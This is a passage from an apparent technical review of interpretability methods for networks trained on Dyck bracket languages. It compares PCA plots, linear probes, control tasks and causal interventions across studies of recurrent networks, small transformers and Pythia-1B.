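The first component explains about 61 percent of the variance and the second about 15 percent. The first completes half a wave and the second a whole one, so plotting them against each other gives a smooth arc. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this closely. Pulling the point back towards a centre spreads the variance more evenly across the components, but they still oscillate.

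A random walk is a poor explanation for a path that returns every ten tokens, because the first two components of a 2,560-step random walk have periods of 5,120 and 2,560 steps. A period of ten would belong to component 512, which would explain about 0.0002 percent of the variance. The proof also requires far more dimensions than steps, so it would apply to the FSRM on this run only if the model's state contained far more than 2,560 numbers.

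Slow drift could still affect the shape of the plot. A loop that shifts a little on every cycle looks like a spring, and the shift might come from random movement or from the hidden state gradually settling after its random start. Takashiro and colleagues relate the spring shape to stack depth. Colouring the points by token position would show whether time also contributes.

A network can also oscillate with a period that its input does not set. *Structural and dynamical strategies to prevent runaway excitation in reservoir computing* (2026) applied PCA to the states of recurrent networks used as reservoirs, in which training adjusts only the output layer. In unstructured networks with a strong negative bias, all the plotted components oscillated with a period of two steps. This could easily be mistaken for a response to alternating opening and closing brackets. Feeding the network cycles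 of different lengths would help distinguish the two, because the period of a response to the brackets should change with the input.

The same study found that components could differ in size by many orders of magnitude. Scaling each to the same range revealed weak components that changed in step with the input pulses. The output layer can use these as easily as strong ones by giving them larger weights. The diffuse cloud in Mamba's plot could therefore hide an orderly response in directions along which the hidden state varies less.

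### What the leading components leave out

With 30 bracket types, the first principal component can track depth even when most of the variance comes from type. For example, a layer might store depth in one unit and the type of the bracket at the top of the stack in 30 others, where the unit for the current type has the value 2 and the other 29 are 0. If all types are equally common and independent of depth, the type units have a total variance of 3.87, compared with 2.25 for depth. But the variance from type is divided equally among 29 directions, with 0.13 in each.

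Depth would then be the first component, explaining only 37 percent of the variance, and the second component would add just 2 percent. A plot of the two would seem to show that the layer represents depth and almost ignores type, even though a simple classifier could read the type perfectly from the full state. The same could be true of the FSRM's second layer, whose state must also contain the type.

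One way to test whether the omitted directions matter is to remove them and see whether the network still behaves the same way. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, did this with small transformers trained on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20,10). The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and appeared to work much like the one Yao and colleagues built by hand.

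Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens a transformer attends to. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings and found their main directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. When they plotted the vectors along two of these directions, the points were arranged by depth. They then projected every key and query onto the leading directions, left the rest of the transformer unchanged, and compared its predictions with the original's.

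They scored predictions of closing brackets at least ten positions from their matching opening brackets. They mainly compared new strings whose pattern of openings and closings had appeared in training with different bracket types, and strings whose pattern was new. For example, `[]()` has the same pattern as `(){}`, but `[()]` does not. On familiar patterns, the simplified transformer needed only four dimensions to reproduce nearly all of the original's predictions. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was almost always right.

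The transformer therefore needed information outside the first four directions to handle new patterns. A researcher who looked only at the familiar strings would have concluded that four dimensions were enough and that the transformer could not generalize beyond those strings.

Simplifying a network can also make it look better than it is. Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's attention with a rule that attended only to the highest-scoring token, and the simplified transformer matched the original well on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the original was about 75 percent accurate and the simplified version was slightly more accurate. A simplified account of a network may therefore describe an algorithm that the network only approximates.

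The FSRM's plots carry a similar risk because a 5-regular run contains only one pattern of openings and closings. Components that describe this run well may omit directions that matter on random strings. One could test this by keeping only the plotted components of layer 2 and comparing the network's predictions on 5-regular and random strings.

### From a plot to a measurement

A plot coloured by depth shows that depth is related to some of the variation, but it does not say how much of the total depth explains. To measure this, one can group hidden states by a chosen variable and compare the spread within the groups with the spread overall:

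`share explained = 1 − (average squared distance from the group mean) / (average squared distance from the overall mean)`

The share is 1 if all states in each group are identical and 0 if the groups have the same mean. Unlike a two-dimensional plot, this measure uses every direction of the hidden state. It also does not require the variable to be linearly related to the state.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, used this kind of measurement on a transformer trained on hidden Dyck strings. They scattered each string's ten pairs of brackets, all of one type, in order among random background symbols, so the transformer had to follow the brackets across irregular gaps. They then grouped the transformer's states in two ways, by the number of open brackets and by the full sequence of brackets so far.

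| Grouping variable | Variance explained | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|
| Number of open brackets | 16 to 42% | 58 to 84% |
| Full sequence of brackets so far | About 97% | About 3% |

In a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's final layer, Yan and colleagues found that the states reflected the full sequence and not just the number of open brackets. With one bracket type, a stack would store only that number, so the transformer's state contained much that a stack would have discarded. After seven brackets, for instance, there are 35 possible sequences but only four possible numbers of open brackets. The sequences `()()()(` and `((()))(` both leave one bracket open, so a stack would have the same contents after each.

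Sequences divide the states into finer groups than counts do, so they always explain at least as much of the variance in the same data, and with few examples per group they will explain more even by chance. Even if the count explains little of the variance, the transformer may still count precisely, because a counter can occupy a direction with little variance. However, the sequence left only 3 percent of the variance unexplained, so almost all the variation that the count missed was related to the order of earlier brackets, not to noise or background symbols.

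A recurrent network benefits more than a transformer from discarding earlier input. For the FSRM, one could compare how much of the variance in hidden states is explained by depth, by depth and the last four tokens, and by the full stack on random Dyck-(30,5) strings. Grouping states by full stack is impractical because most of the roughly 25 million groups would contain one state or none, but researchers can use pairs of strings instead. The variance of a set of states is half the average squared distance between two of them. Dividing the average squared distance between states with the same stack by the average between any two states therefore estimates the share of variance that the stack does not explain.

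The pairs would also have to end with the same four tokens, because of the queue between the FSRM's layers:

| String | Stack contents | Last four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `([{}<>` | `([` | `{}<>` |
| `([Aa{}<>` | `([` | `{}<>` |
| `{[{}<>` | `{[` | `{}<>` |

If the state depended only on the stack and the last four tokens, the first two strings would lead to the same state. Any distance between their states beyond the variation caused by the random starting state would come from the extra pair, `Aa`, which a stack would have removed. The first and third strings have the same depth, stack top and recent tokens, and differ only in the bracket at the bottom of the stack. A network that can close both correctly must reach a different state for each, even if the two states project to the same point in the PCA plot.

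## Reading the stack out of the hidden state with linear probes

Unlike PCA, a linear probe is trained to predict a chosen variable, such as the type of the third open bracket, from directions in the hidden state. Takashiro and colleagues used probes to read all five stack positions from the FSRM on strings 64 times longer than its longest training string. A network that closes every bracket correctly must carry this information in some form, so the result mainly concerns how the hidden state stores it.

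### How a linear probe works

Researchers freeze the network's weights, run it on many strings and save each hidden state h with its correct label, which they work out from the string. The probe then computes a score for every possible label and predicts the one with the highest score:

`scores = A h + b`

Training the probe adjusts only the matrix A and the vector b, usually by logistic regression. A probe that reads n numbers and chooses among 30 bracket types has 30(n + 1) adjustable values. That may be enough to fit chance patterns in the training states, so researchers score the probe on new strings. If the 30 types are equally common, random guessing is right 3.3 percent of the time. The baseline is higher for depth, since always answering "2" would be right about 20 percent of the time on long random strings with a maximum depth of 5.

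Depth is also easier to read. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that depth is a linear function of the number of opening and closing brackets seen so far, so a probe can read it from any state that holds those counts. Probes read depth perfectly from the first layer of Jiang's four-layer transformers, while LSTMs and other recurrent networks built it up over several layers. Bhattamishra and colleagues used a small nonlinear probe to recover depth without error from an LSTM's cell state. These depth-probing results would be the same whether a network kept a counter or a stack.

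Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried to read the stack contents. They attached ten linear layers to an LSTM, one for each stack position, and trained them together with the network on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 tokens. The layers still worked on strings of 52 to 150 tokens. Because this training rewarded the LSTM for making its stack readable, the experiment doesn't show whether an LSTM would do so without the reward. Probing a frozen network avoids this problem, since training the probe can't change the network.

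### Earlier probes of recurrent networks

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used probes to choose between two explanations of how a network computes its answers. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), relatives of the LSTM, to evaluate bracketed sums such as `(5 - ((2 - 3) + 7))`. A recursive strategy would work out each inner bracket separately and keep the unfinished results on a stack. A cumulative strategy would keep a running total and need a stack only for earlier plus and minus signs, to know whether to add or subtract once a bracket closes. After the 3 in this example, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the inner bracket, and the cumulative one holds 6, which is 5 − 2 + 3.

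Hupkes and colleagues trained a linear probe, which they called a diagnostic classifier, to predict each strategy's intermediate values. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with their targets, compared with 0.52 for the recursive probe. Comparing the scores is more informative than either score alone, because the two probes read the same states and differ only in the strategy they test. The cumulative account was still incomplete, because it fitted poorly when the nesting was on the right, as in the example, and the values read from the network changed gradually where the strategy's values would jump.

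In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used a linear model to predict nesting depth, the number of open phrases at each word, from the hidden state of an LSTM trained on Wikipedia text. Later words tend to be more deeply nested, so they chose 4,033 words that evenly covered every combination of six positions and six depths. The linear model explained 85 percent of the variance in depth, which word position alone could not have done.

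They also trained a linear decoder to read whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural from the states at the subject, then applied it unchanged to later words. In sentences like "the boy near the cars greets the guy", two units kept the subject's number until the verb, while a decoder that read the rest of the network switched to the number of the most recent noun. A decoder on either set of units could pass a test just after the subject, so a probe for memory has to be tested on later words too.

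### Five stack positions in the FSRM

Takashiro and colleagues used a probe with five classifier heads to read the bracket stack from the hidden state. Each head predicts which of the 30 bracket types is at one stack position, counted from the top. They trained the heads on frozen hidden states from strings of 10 to 40 tokens and tested them on strings of 2,560 tokens with a maximum depth of 5. They plotted each head's accuracy against the bracket's age, the number of tokens since the network read it.

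The heads have these targets during the string `([{}`:

| Token read | Head 1 (stack top) | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | not scored | no entry | no entry |
| `[` | not scored | `(`, age 1 | no entry |
| `{` | not scored | `[`, age 1 | `(`, age 2 |
| `}` | `[`, age 2 | `(`, age 3 | no entry |

Takashiro and colleagues left out brackets of age 0, because the network has just received their type as input. When `{` closes, `[` moves from head 2 to head 1 and `(` moves from head 3 to head 2. For every head to score high, what can be read from the hidden state must therefore shift at each push and pop.

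The heads could still read all five positions in the FSRM. In the baseline models, they mostly recovered only the top position or became less accurate as brackets aged. These results are much more specific evidence than the energy trace or the PCA plot, because they concern the types of individual brackets and can be compared with a clear chance level.

The oldest open bracket in a 40-token string has age 38. The heads can read older brackets only if the state still encodes them along the directions the heads learned from younger ones. How far past age 38 the test goes depends on the pattern of the strings, which Takashiro and colleagues do not specify for this probe. If the strings were random, with openings and closings equally likely, about 6 percent of the brackets opened on an empty stack would stay open for more than 38 tokens and 0.3 percent for more than 100. If they were regular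 runs, the opening series would stay open until the end, and no answer would depend on the lower entries. Reading those entries after 2,000 tokens would be a much stronger result.

### Reading deeper stacks

A second test kept the strings at 10 to 40 tokens but raised the maximum depth to 10. The network had been trained only on depths up to 5. Takashiro and colleagues left its weights unchanged but trained new heads on the deeper strings, because the old strings contain no examples for stack positions 6 to 10. The heads remained substantially more accurate on the FSRM than on the baselines.

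The result suggests that the FSRM's learned update still stores brackets in a linearly readable form at depths absent from its training data. But the new heads could have found new directions, so the code for the top five positions may have changed. Applying the original five heads to the deeper strings would test this. The output layer was also trained only on depths up to 5, and it may be unable to use entries that a newly trained head can read.

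Short strings also make the deeper test easier to pass without a stack. No open bracket can be older than 38 tokens, so a network that kept a general record of recent tokens would have much of the information it needs. The long strings and the deep strings test different things, and strings that were both long and deep would be harder than either.

### What correct answers already imply

Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues proved that a recurrent network that closes every bracket correctly must store the types and order of all open brackets in its current state. For the FSRM, that state includes the queue between the layers.

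One can also read the stack without a probe, by feeding each of the network's outputs back in as its next token. After `([{`, a correct network outputs `}`. It then outputs `]`, `)`, and finally `*`, which marks the empty stack. These outputs list the stack from top to bottom, and the procedure adds no trained parameters.

This procedure also works as a measurement when the network makes mistakes. Full stacks in Dyck-(30,5) take 24.5 bits to tell apart. If the procedure recovered 90 percent of randomly chosen full stacks without an error, the state would have to carry at least 21.6 of those bits. This follows from Fano's inequality, a standard bound on how accurately anyone can guess from incomplete information.

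In a transformer, correct answers imply less about any single state, because attention can return to earlier tokens. Finding the whole stack in the latest token's state would therefore tell us something new about where the transformer keeps the information. In a recurrent network, a probe can add evidence that the state contains some information only if the network's behaviour leaves that in doubt. This is true of the lower stack entries in a 1-regular run, since the network never has to output them.

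Takashiro and colleagues argue that if a probe can read deeper stack entries from the hidden state, this is evidence that the state keeps information for later answers. The state must keep that information whenever the network goes on to close the string correctly. Their more informative finding is that a single weighted sum per bracket type, with weights fixed in advance for each position from the top, can read the entries. A network can pack the stack into one number and still answer perfectly, even though such a probe could not read the entries below the top one.

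### When a linear probe misses a stack

The baselines' low scores are harder to interpret than the FSRM's high ones, because the LSTM and Mamba2 still did reasonably well on random strings of 2,560 tokens. Unless their errors were concentrated on the deeper brackets, their states must have held more of the stack than just the top.

The numbering of the heads could account for part of the gap. In the LSTM that Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues built by hand, each entry stays in the slot where it was written, and slots count from the bottom of the stack. Suppose that a network uses such slots, with one unit per bracket type, and consider what a head for the second position from the top would have to answer:

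| Stack, oldest bracket first | Second bracket from the top |
|---|---|
| `([` | `(` |
| `[(` | `[` |
| `([{` | `[` |
| `[({` | `(` |

The head gets the first two rows right only if its score for `(` minus its score for `[` is larger for `([` than for `[(`. Adding `{` in the third slot changes this difference by the same amount in both cases, so the difference must also be larger for `([{` than for `[({`. The last two rows require the opposite, so no linear head can get all four rows right, even though the network stores every stack perfectly.

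The top entry doesn't have this problem because a head can give each slot twice the weight of the one below it, so the highest filled slot outweighs all the others combined. A perfect stack numbered from the bottom would therefore have a readable top entry and less readable lower ones, much like the baselines.

Probe heads numbered from the bottom of the stack would settle the question. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses this numbering to study Pythia-1B, a transformer language model, on Dyck-(4,16). One could train both kinds of head for the FSRM and its baselines and compare the results.

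The result also depends on which vector is probed. In the hand-built LSTM, the cell state holds the whole stack but the output vector holds only the top. Takashiro and colleagues do not say which layer or vector they probed in each model. Running each network on its own answers would show whether a baseline had lost the lower stack entries or stored them where the probe could not detect them.

A trained probe can score highly by finding a direction that the network does not use. For this reason, some studies of bracket transformers, such as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), pair probes with interventions.

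### Control tasks and untrained networks

Some of a probe's accuracy can come from what the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by also training probes on a control task with arbitrary answers. The main task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The language model could not have learned these labels, so the probe had to memorize them. Selectivity is accuracy on the main task minus accuracy on the control task.

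They tested ELMo, a pretrained language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions, and an untrained LSTM layer of the same kind on top of ELMo's word vectors:

| Hidden states | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
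| Untrained LSTM | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorizing. The last two rows show that accuracy alone can be misleading, since training the network improved it by only 0.3 points. Selectivity differed more, which suggests that the probe relied more on word identity when applied to the untrained network.

This method does not carry over directly to stack contents. Giving each of the 30 bracket types a different random label only renames them. A head that can read the types can learn the new names just as well, so selectivity would be zero even if the hidden state encoded the stack perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related failure with words. Its probe scored 74.48 percent on a control task and looked less selective than the probes it was compared with, although other experiments suggested the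 opposite. Its explanation is that hidden states can themselves contain the information a control task needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects more generally that such tasks may be trivial, because the best strategy is pure memorization.

A control can instead target a shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls.

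The equivalent control for brackets would shuffle the type of, say, the third stack entry among states that share the same last four tokens. Any accuracy that remained after the shuffle would come from those tokens. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) used a weaker control for its depth probes, randomizing the labels and finding accuracy close to chance. If each state gets its own random label, a probe can't learn anything that carries over to new strings, so almost any probe would pass this control.

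Tiwari and colleagues also compiled a known Dyck-1 program into a transformer's weights and confirmed that their probe detected its depth count. A similar check for stack contents could apply the five heads to the hand-built slot networks. It would show that heads numbered from the top miss entries stored from the bottom.

Memorization is a smaller worry for the FSRM probe than for part-of-speech probes. If the bracket types are random, a probe head can predict a bracket's type in new strings with better than chance accuracy (1/30) only if the hidden state carries information about that bracket. That information need not come from a learned stack, because even an untrained recurrent network can hold fading traces of its recent input, and a trained probe may extract part of the stack from them.

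For example, suppose each bracket type has one unit that keeps 90 percent of its value at every token, gains 1 when a bracket of that type opens and loses 1 when one closes. After `([{}`, the units for `(`, `[` and `{` hold 0.73, 0.81 and −0.10, and the other 27 hold 0. The largest value belongs to `[`, which is the top of the stack, so a linear head reads it correctly even though nobody trained these units. Running the full probe on an untrained FSRM would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the architecture alone. Takashiro and colleagues report neither this comparison nor a control task.

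### Brackets that have already closed

The fading units also keep information that a stack discards. The value of −0.10 for `{` is a trace of a bracket that has already closed, which a stack would have removed. A head that selected the lowest value would pick out this trace. A network with a general memory of recent tokens may retain closed brackets just as well as open ones.

One can therefore add a head for closed brackets. It should skip brackets that closed within the last four tokens, because the FSRM's queue still holds summaries of those. In both strings below, `A` and `a` are a pair that closed earlier, and the stack at the end is `([`:

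| String | Ordinary stack | Last bracket stored at each depth | General memory of recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([Aa{}<>` | `A` gone | `A` gone | `A` may remain |
| `([{Aa}<>Bb` | `A` gone | `A` remains | `A` may remain |

The third column shows the design that Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn describe, which overwrites a closed bracket only when another opens at the same depth. In the first string, `{` and `<` both overwrite `A`, so a probe that could still read `A` would suggest a general memory. In the second string, no later bracket opens at that depth, so a readable `A` could come from either a general memory or this design.

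The comparison must account for age. At the end of the first string, `A` has age 5 and the open bracket `[` has age 6, so a memory that only faded with time would hold `A` slightly better. If heads trained in the same way could read `[` but not `A`, the network would be keeping brackets based on whether they were still open.

A faint trace of `A` would not rule out a stack, because a network can leave traces in directions that do not affect its later updates. It is more useful to measure the gap between open and closed brackets of similar age, and how that gap grows as both get older. Takashiro and colleagues do not report testing closed brackets, but their plots already group open brackets by age, so adding closed ones would only require new probe heads on the same frozen states.

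## Testing whether the network uses what can be read out

To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the network's answers change as they should. In small transformers trained on Dyck languages, removing the directions that encode depth had almost no effect on the choice of closing bracket. In transformers trained on a counter language, a similar removal caused errors on almost every string. Takashiro and colleagues report no interventions on the FSRM, so it is still unknown whether its answers depend on the directions their probes found.

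### Three ways to change a hidden state

Removal deletes part of the state. Suppose a probe has found r directions that encode a variable, and the columns of a matrix U are unit vectors at right angles that span those directions. The edited state is:

`h' = h − U Uᵀ h`

If removing the r directions used for the readout from the hidden state makes the network's answers worse, the network needed something in those directions. The usual control removes r random directions. On average, these contain only a fraction r/n of the squared length of a state of n numbers, so the control often changes the state very little. A stricter control would remove directions along which the state varies as much as it does along the tested ones. Removal also sets the deleted component to zero, a value that may never have occurred in training. Replacing the component with its average over many strings reduces this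 problem.

Swapping copies part of the state from another run. The network reads a host string and a donor string, and the researcher replaces the host's component with the donor's:

`h' = h_host + U Uᵀ (h_donor − h_host)`

If those directions hold the type of the second open bracket, the host run should close that bracket with the donor's type and all others with their original types. A swap can therefore test for a specific new answer, while removing the directions mostly tests for damage. One control swaps r random directions. Another uses a donor with the same value of the variable, which should leave the answers unchanged. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard that requires such swaps to work for every variable in a proposed algorithm.

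Writing in sets a variable to a chosen value without a donor. If a probe reads depth as `w·h + b`, the following edit makes it read exactly d:

`h' = h + (d − w·h − b) w / |w|²`

Its control is a step of the same length in a random direction.

Partial edits can produce states that no real string would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example with the output `h_1 − h_2 + h_3/2 + h_4/2`. On real inputs the first two numbers always cancel, so they never affect the output. With some numbers filled in, a swap gives a different impression:

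| State | Numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Host | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Donor | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Host with the donor's first number | (5, 1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| Host with the donor's whole state | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 0 |

Exact cancellation like this is unlikely in practice, as the same paper notes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a more realistic version, in which the swapped direction combines two parts. One changes with the variable but doesn't affect the output, and the other is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but normally doesn't.

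The last row of the table suggests checking the result against a swap of the whole state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from the 2023 work in which swapping one direction in a language model cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7 percent, while swapping the layer's entire output gave −8 percent on the same measure. The check is not conclusive, because a direction validated in the 2023 work also had a larger effect than the whole swap. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common these false positives are, and it also mentions self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an edit. A removal that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the network ignores the variable.

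### Depth and the stack top in Dyck transformers

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on Dyck-(20,10) and on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. They scored the networks on closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets, and each of the four networks trained on the harder languages got more than 99.8 percent right.

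A linear probe could read depth from these networks. In the Dyck-(20,10) network, its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth on new strings, and in the harder networks it explained 71 to 89 percent of the variance. But removing the depth directions from the harder networks did not lower their accuracy.

They also tested distance, which measures how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. The table shows how much accuracy the Dyck-(20,10) network lost when they removed directions from its 64-dimensional state:

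| Directions removed | Loss from distance directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing 16 distance directions caused a loss of 0.316, but removing random directions did about twice as much damage, as the last column shows. The directions the probe found therefore mattered less than most, and the loss alone is not evidence that the network used distance.

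Blocking attention had a very different effect. At a closing bracket, the second layer puts at least about 98 percent of its attention on the stack top. Sharma and colleagues blocked this connection by setting its score to minus infinity, so the layer had to attend to other tokens. Accuracy in the harder networks fell by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 when they blocked a random connection.

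This comparison is less even than it looks. All the other tokens share the remaining attention, about 2 percent, so a typical random connection carries almost none. The control shows that blocking a connection is harmless in itself. The large drop shows that the network gets the bracket's type through this one connection and has no other route for it.

A second experiment supports this. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the network got the matching closing bracket wrong, then restored states from the original run one at a time. At the closing bracket's position, restoring a state from before the second layer's attention fixed none of the errors, and restoring one from after it fixed all of them. They point out that the second result was guaranteed, because the network then runs the same computation on the same numbers as in the original run. The first result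 shows that the type had not reached this position earlier. But the location can vary between training runs, as one extra network reached similar accuracy by using attention in its first layer.

Sharma and colleagues also trained a probe that read the type of the stack top from the state without error. Removing the direction it found had a much smaller effect than blocking attention, so they conclude that the network uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the state. This conclusion is doubtful. A code for 20 types can occupy up to 19 directions, so removing one may leave most of it intact. The output layer reads only the final state, so the type must be there for the network to answer correctly.

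The result for depth and distance also has a caveat, which Sharma and colleagues state. They trained the probes on states from the final block, where attention has already found the matching bracket and the output layer needs only its type. The network could still use depth to find that bracket. To test this, they removed the probe directions from the queries and keys and recomputed the attention weights. Attention to the stack top fell by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89 when they removed 8, 16 and 32 dimensions.

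The geometry that seemed unused therefore probably helps compute the attention pattern. The transformer that Yao and colleagues built by hand similarly uses depth to find the most recent open bracket. But Sharma and colleagues compare these drops only with the weak effects of removal from the state, not with the effect of removing random directions from the queries and keys. That control matters because removing eight random directions from the state had reduced accuracy by almost half.

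### When depth is the answer

Tiwari and colleagues had used probes to find depth in transformers trained on counter languages, but had not tested whether the networks used it. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) tested this by removing the depth information that probes found. The main experiment used Shuffle-6, which has six bracket types that must each balance but may cross one another. Singh trained a one-layer transformer to mark every legal next bracket, then trained a separate depth probe for each type and took the main direction from each probe's weights. Removing one such direction from the 64-dimensional state cut the share of fully correct strings to nearly zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Singh also reports results for Shuffle languages with two, four and eight types.

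This result probably differs from the Dyck result because the correct output depends on depth in a Shuffle language and on the type of the stack top in a Dyck language. In a Shuffle language, an opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal exactly when at least one bracket of its type is open. The output layer therefore needs only information about which of the six counts are above zero.

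| | Shuffle-6 (Singh) | Dyck-(k,m) (Sharma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer scored | All legal next brackets | The right closing bracket |
| What determines it | The depth of each type | The type of the stack top |
| Measure | Whole strings without an error | Closing brackets far from their partners |
| Effect of removing depth | Accuracy close to zero | No loss |

Singh removed the direction from the transformer's final states and passed them straight to the output layer. Suppose the output layer marks `)` as legal when the component along this direction is large. Removal sets that component to zero at every position, so the network would never mark `)` as legal. Every string that contains a round bracket would then count as wrong, because it would have at least one error. Accuracy per position fell less than accuracy per string, as one would expect.

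The experiment therefore shows that the output layer reads depth from roughly the direction the probe found. It does not show that the transformer used depth in its earlier computation. It also does not test whether the transformer tracks the order of the brackets, which a Shuffle language does not require.

Singh's random control shows that not every small change breaks the output layer. But a random direction in the 64-dimensional state contains on average less than 2 percent of the state's squared length, and the depth direction may contain much more, so removing it may be a larger change. Singh could have compared removing the depth direction with removing other high-variance directions, or replaced the depth component with its average instead of zero.

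No one has directly tested the explanation based on the answer, and the two experiments also differ in their networks and scoring. The networks of Sharma and colleagues could be used to test it, because they also predict when a string ends, which depends on depth. If the explanation is right, removing depth from the final state should make the networks worse at predicting the end of a string but should not affect their choice of closing bracket.

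### A stack subspace in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tried to remove the stack contents from Pythia-1B, a 16-layer language model trained on ordinary text and code. They gave it Dyck-(4,16) strings as separate brackets after the word "Brackets:". Wherever the next token was a closing bracket, they checked whether the model ranked the correct bracket above every other token in its vocabulary.

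The model predicted the correct closing bracket 61.4 percent of the time. In 77 percent of its errors, it predicted an opening bracket, which was often also legal, rather than a closing bracket of the wrong type. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first at 86 percent of positions.

Ji and colleagues fitted the part of the state that depends on the stack with a sum over its slots:

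`h ≈ b + Σ_i (o_i + e_i,a)`

The vector o_i marks slot i as occupied, and e_i,a is an offset for the type a of the bracket in it. The four offsets for a slot add up to zero, so they span three directions. Six slots with one occupancy direction and three type directions each give 24 directions in total. Ji and colleagues removed these from the outputs of five feed-forward blocks and three attention heads in the early layers, then let the rest of the model run. They tested the result on 384 new strings:

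| Directions removed | Right closing bracket ranked first | Preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 100% |
| 24 stack directions | 14.8% | 37% |
| 24 random directions, five draws | 58.4 to 62.6% | 97 to 102% |

Accuracy could fall just because the model predicted more opening brackets, so the table's last column gives the preference, which compares the scores of the right closing bracket and a randomly chosen wrong one. Opening brackets do not affect this measure. The preference fell by almost two thirds, which shows that the removal also damaged the model's information about bracket type.

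This is better evidence of use than either removal in the small transformers, because the later layers computed from the edited states. Removing depth or type early can disrupt the search for the matching bracket as well as the final answer. But the 24 directions encode both depth and type, since the number of occupied slots is the depth. Removing the six occupancy directions and the 18 type directions separately would show which set the model depends on.

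The random control has the same weakness as Singh's. At layer 5, the fitted stack code explained 8.1 percent of the variance in the model's state. The state has 2,048 dimensions, so 24 random dimensions would contain only about 1.2 percent on average. Removing the stack directions may have caused more damage partly because it changed the states more. Still, 8.1 percent is a small share for directions with such a large effect, and a plot of the leading principal components could easily miss them.

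### Recurrent networks that store order by size

The methods above look for a variable in its own set of directions, but a recurrent network may not store it that way. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás et al., 2024) studies GRUs trained to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 types, and then repeat them in order. The smallest networks stored every token along the same directions and marked its position by the magnitude of its vector. The paper calls this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time to reach the next token.

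A simplified version shows how it works. Let token a be the vector (1, 0) and b be (0, 1), and multiply the tokens in positions 1, 2 and 3 by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, b becomes:

`(1, 0) + 0.1 (0, 1) + 0.01 (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)`

The larger number shows that the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0, 0.11), so the next token is b, and so on. Adding 0.1 × [(1, 0) − (0, 1)] changes the second token to a and gives (1.1, 0.01), the code for a, a, b. No direction holds the second token alone, so swapping directions could not change it without affecting the other tokens.

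The edit that Csordás and colleagues used on real networks follows the same rule, with ⊙ for multiplication unit by unit:

`h' = h + s_j ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])`

`s_j = g γ^j + β j + b`

E holds one learned vector per token type, and s_j gives the size of position j in each unit. Csordás and colleagues kept the GRU fixed and trained only E and the four scaling vectors g, γ, β and b. They counted an edit as successful if the network then repeated the whole altered sequence correctly. For comparison, they also trained swaps that gave each position, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, its own subspace:

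| Units in GRU | Accuracy without an edit | Swap, one subspace per position | Swap, one subspace per pair | Edit by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
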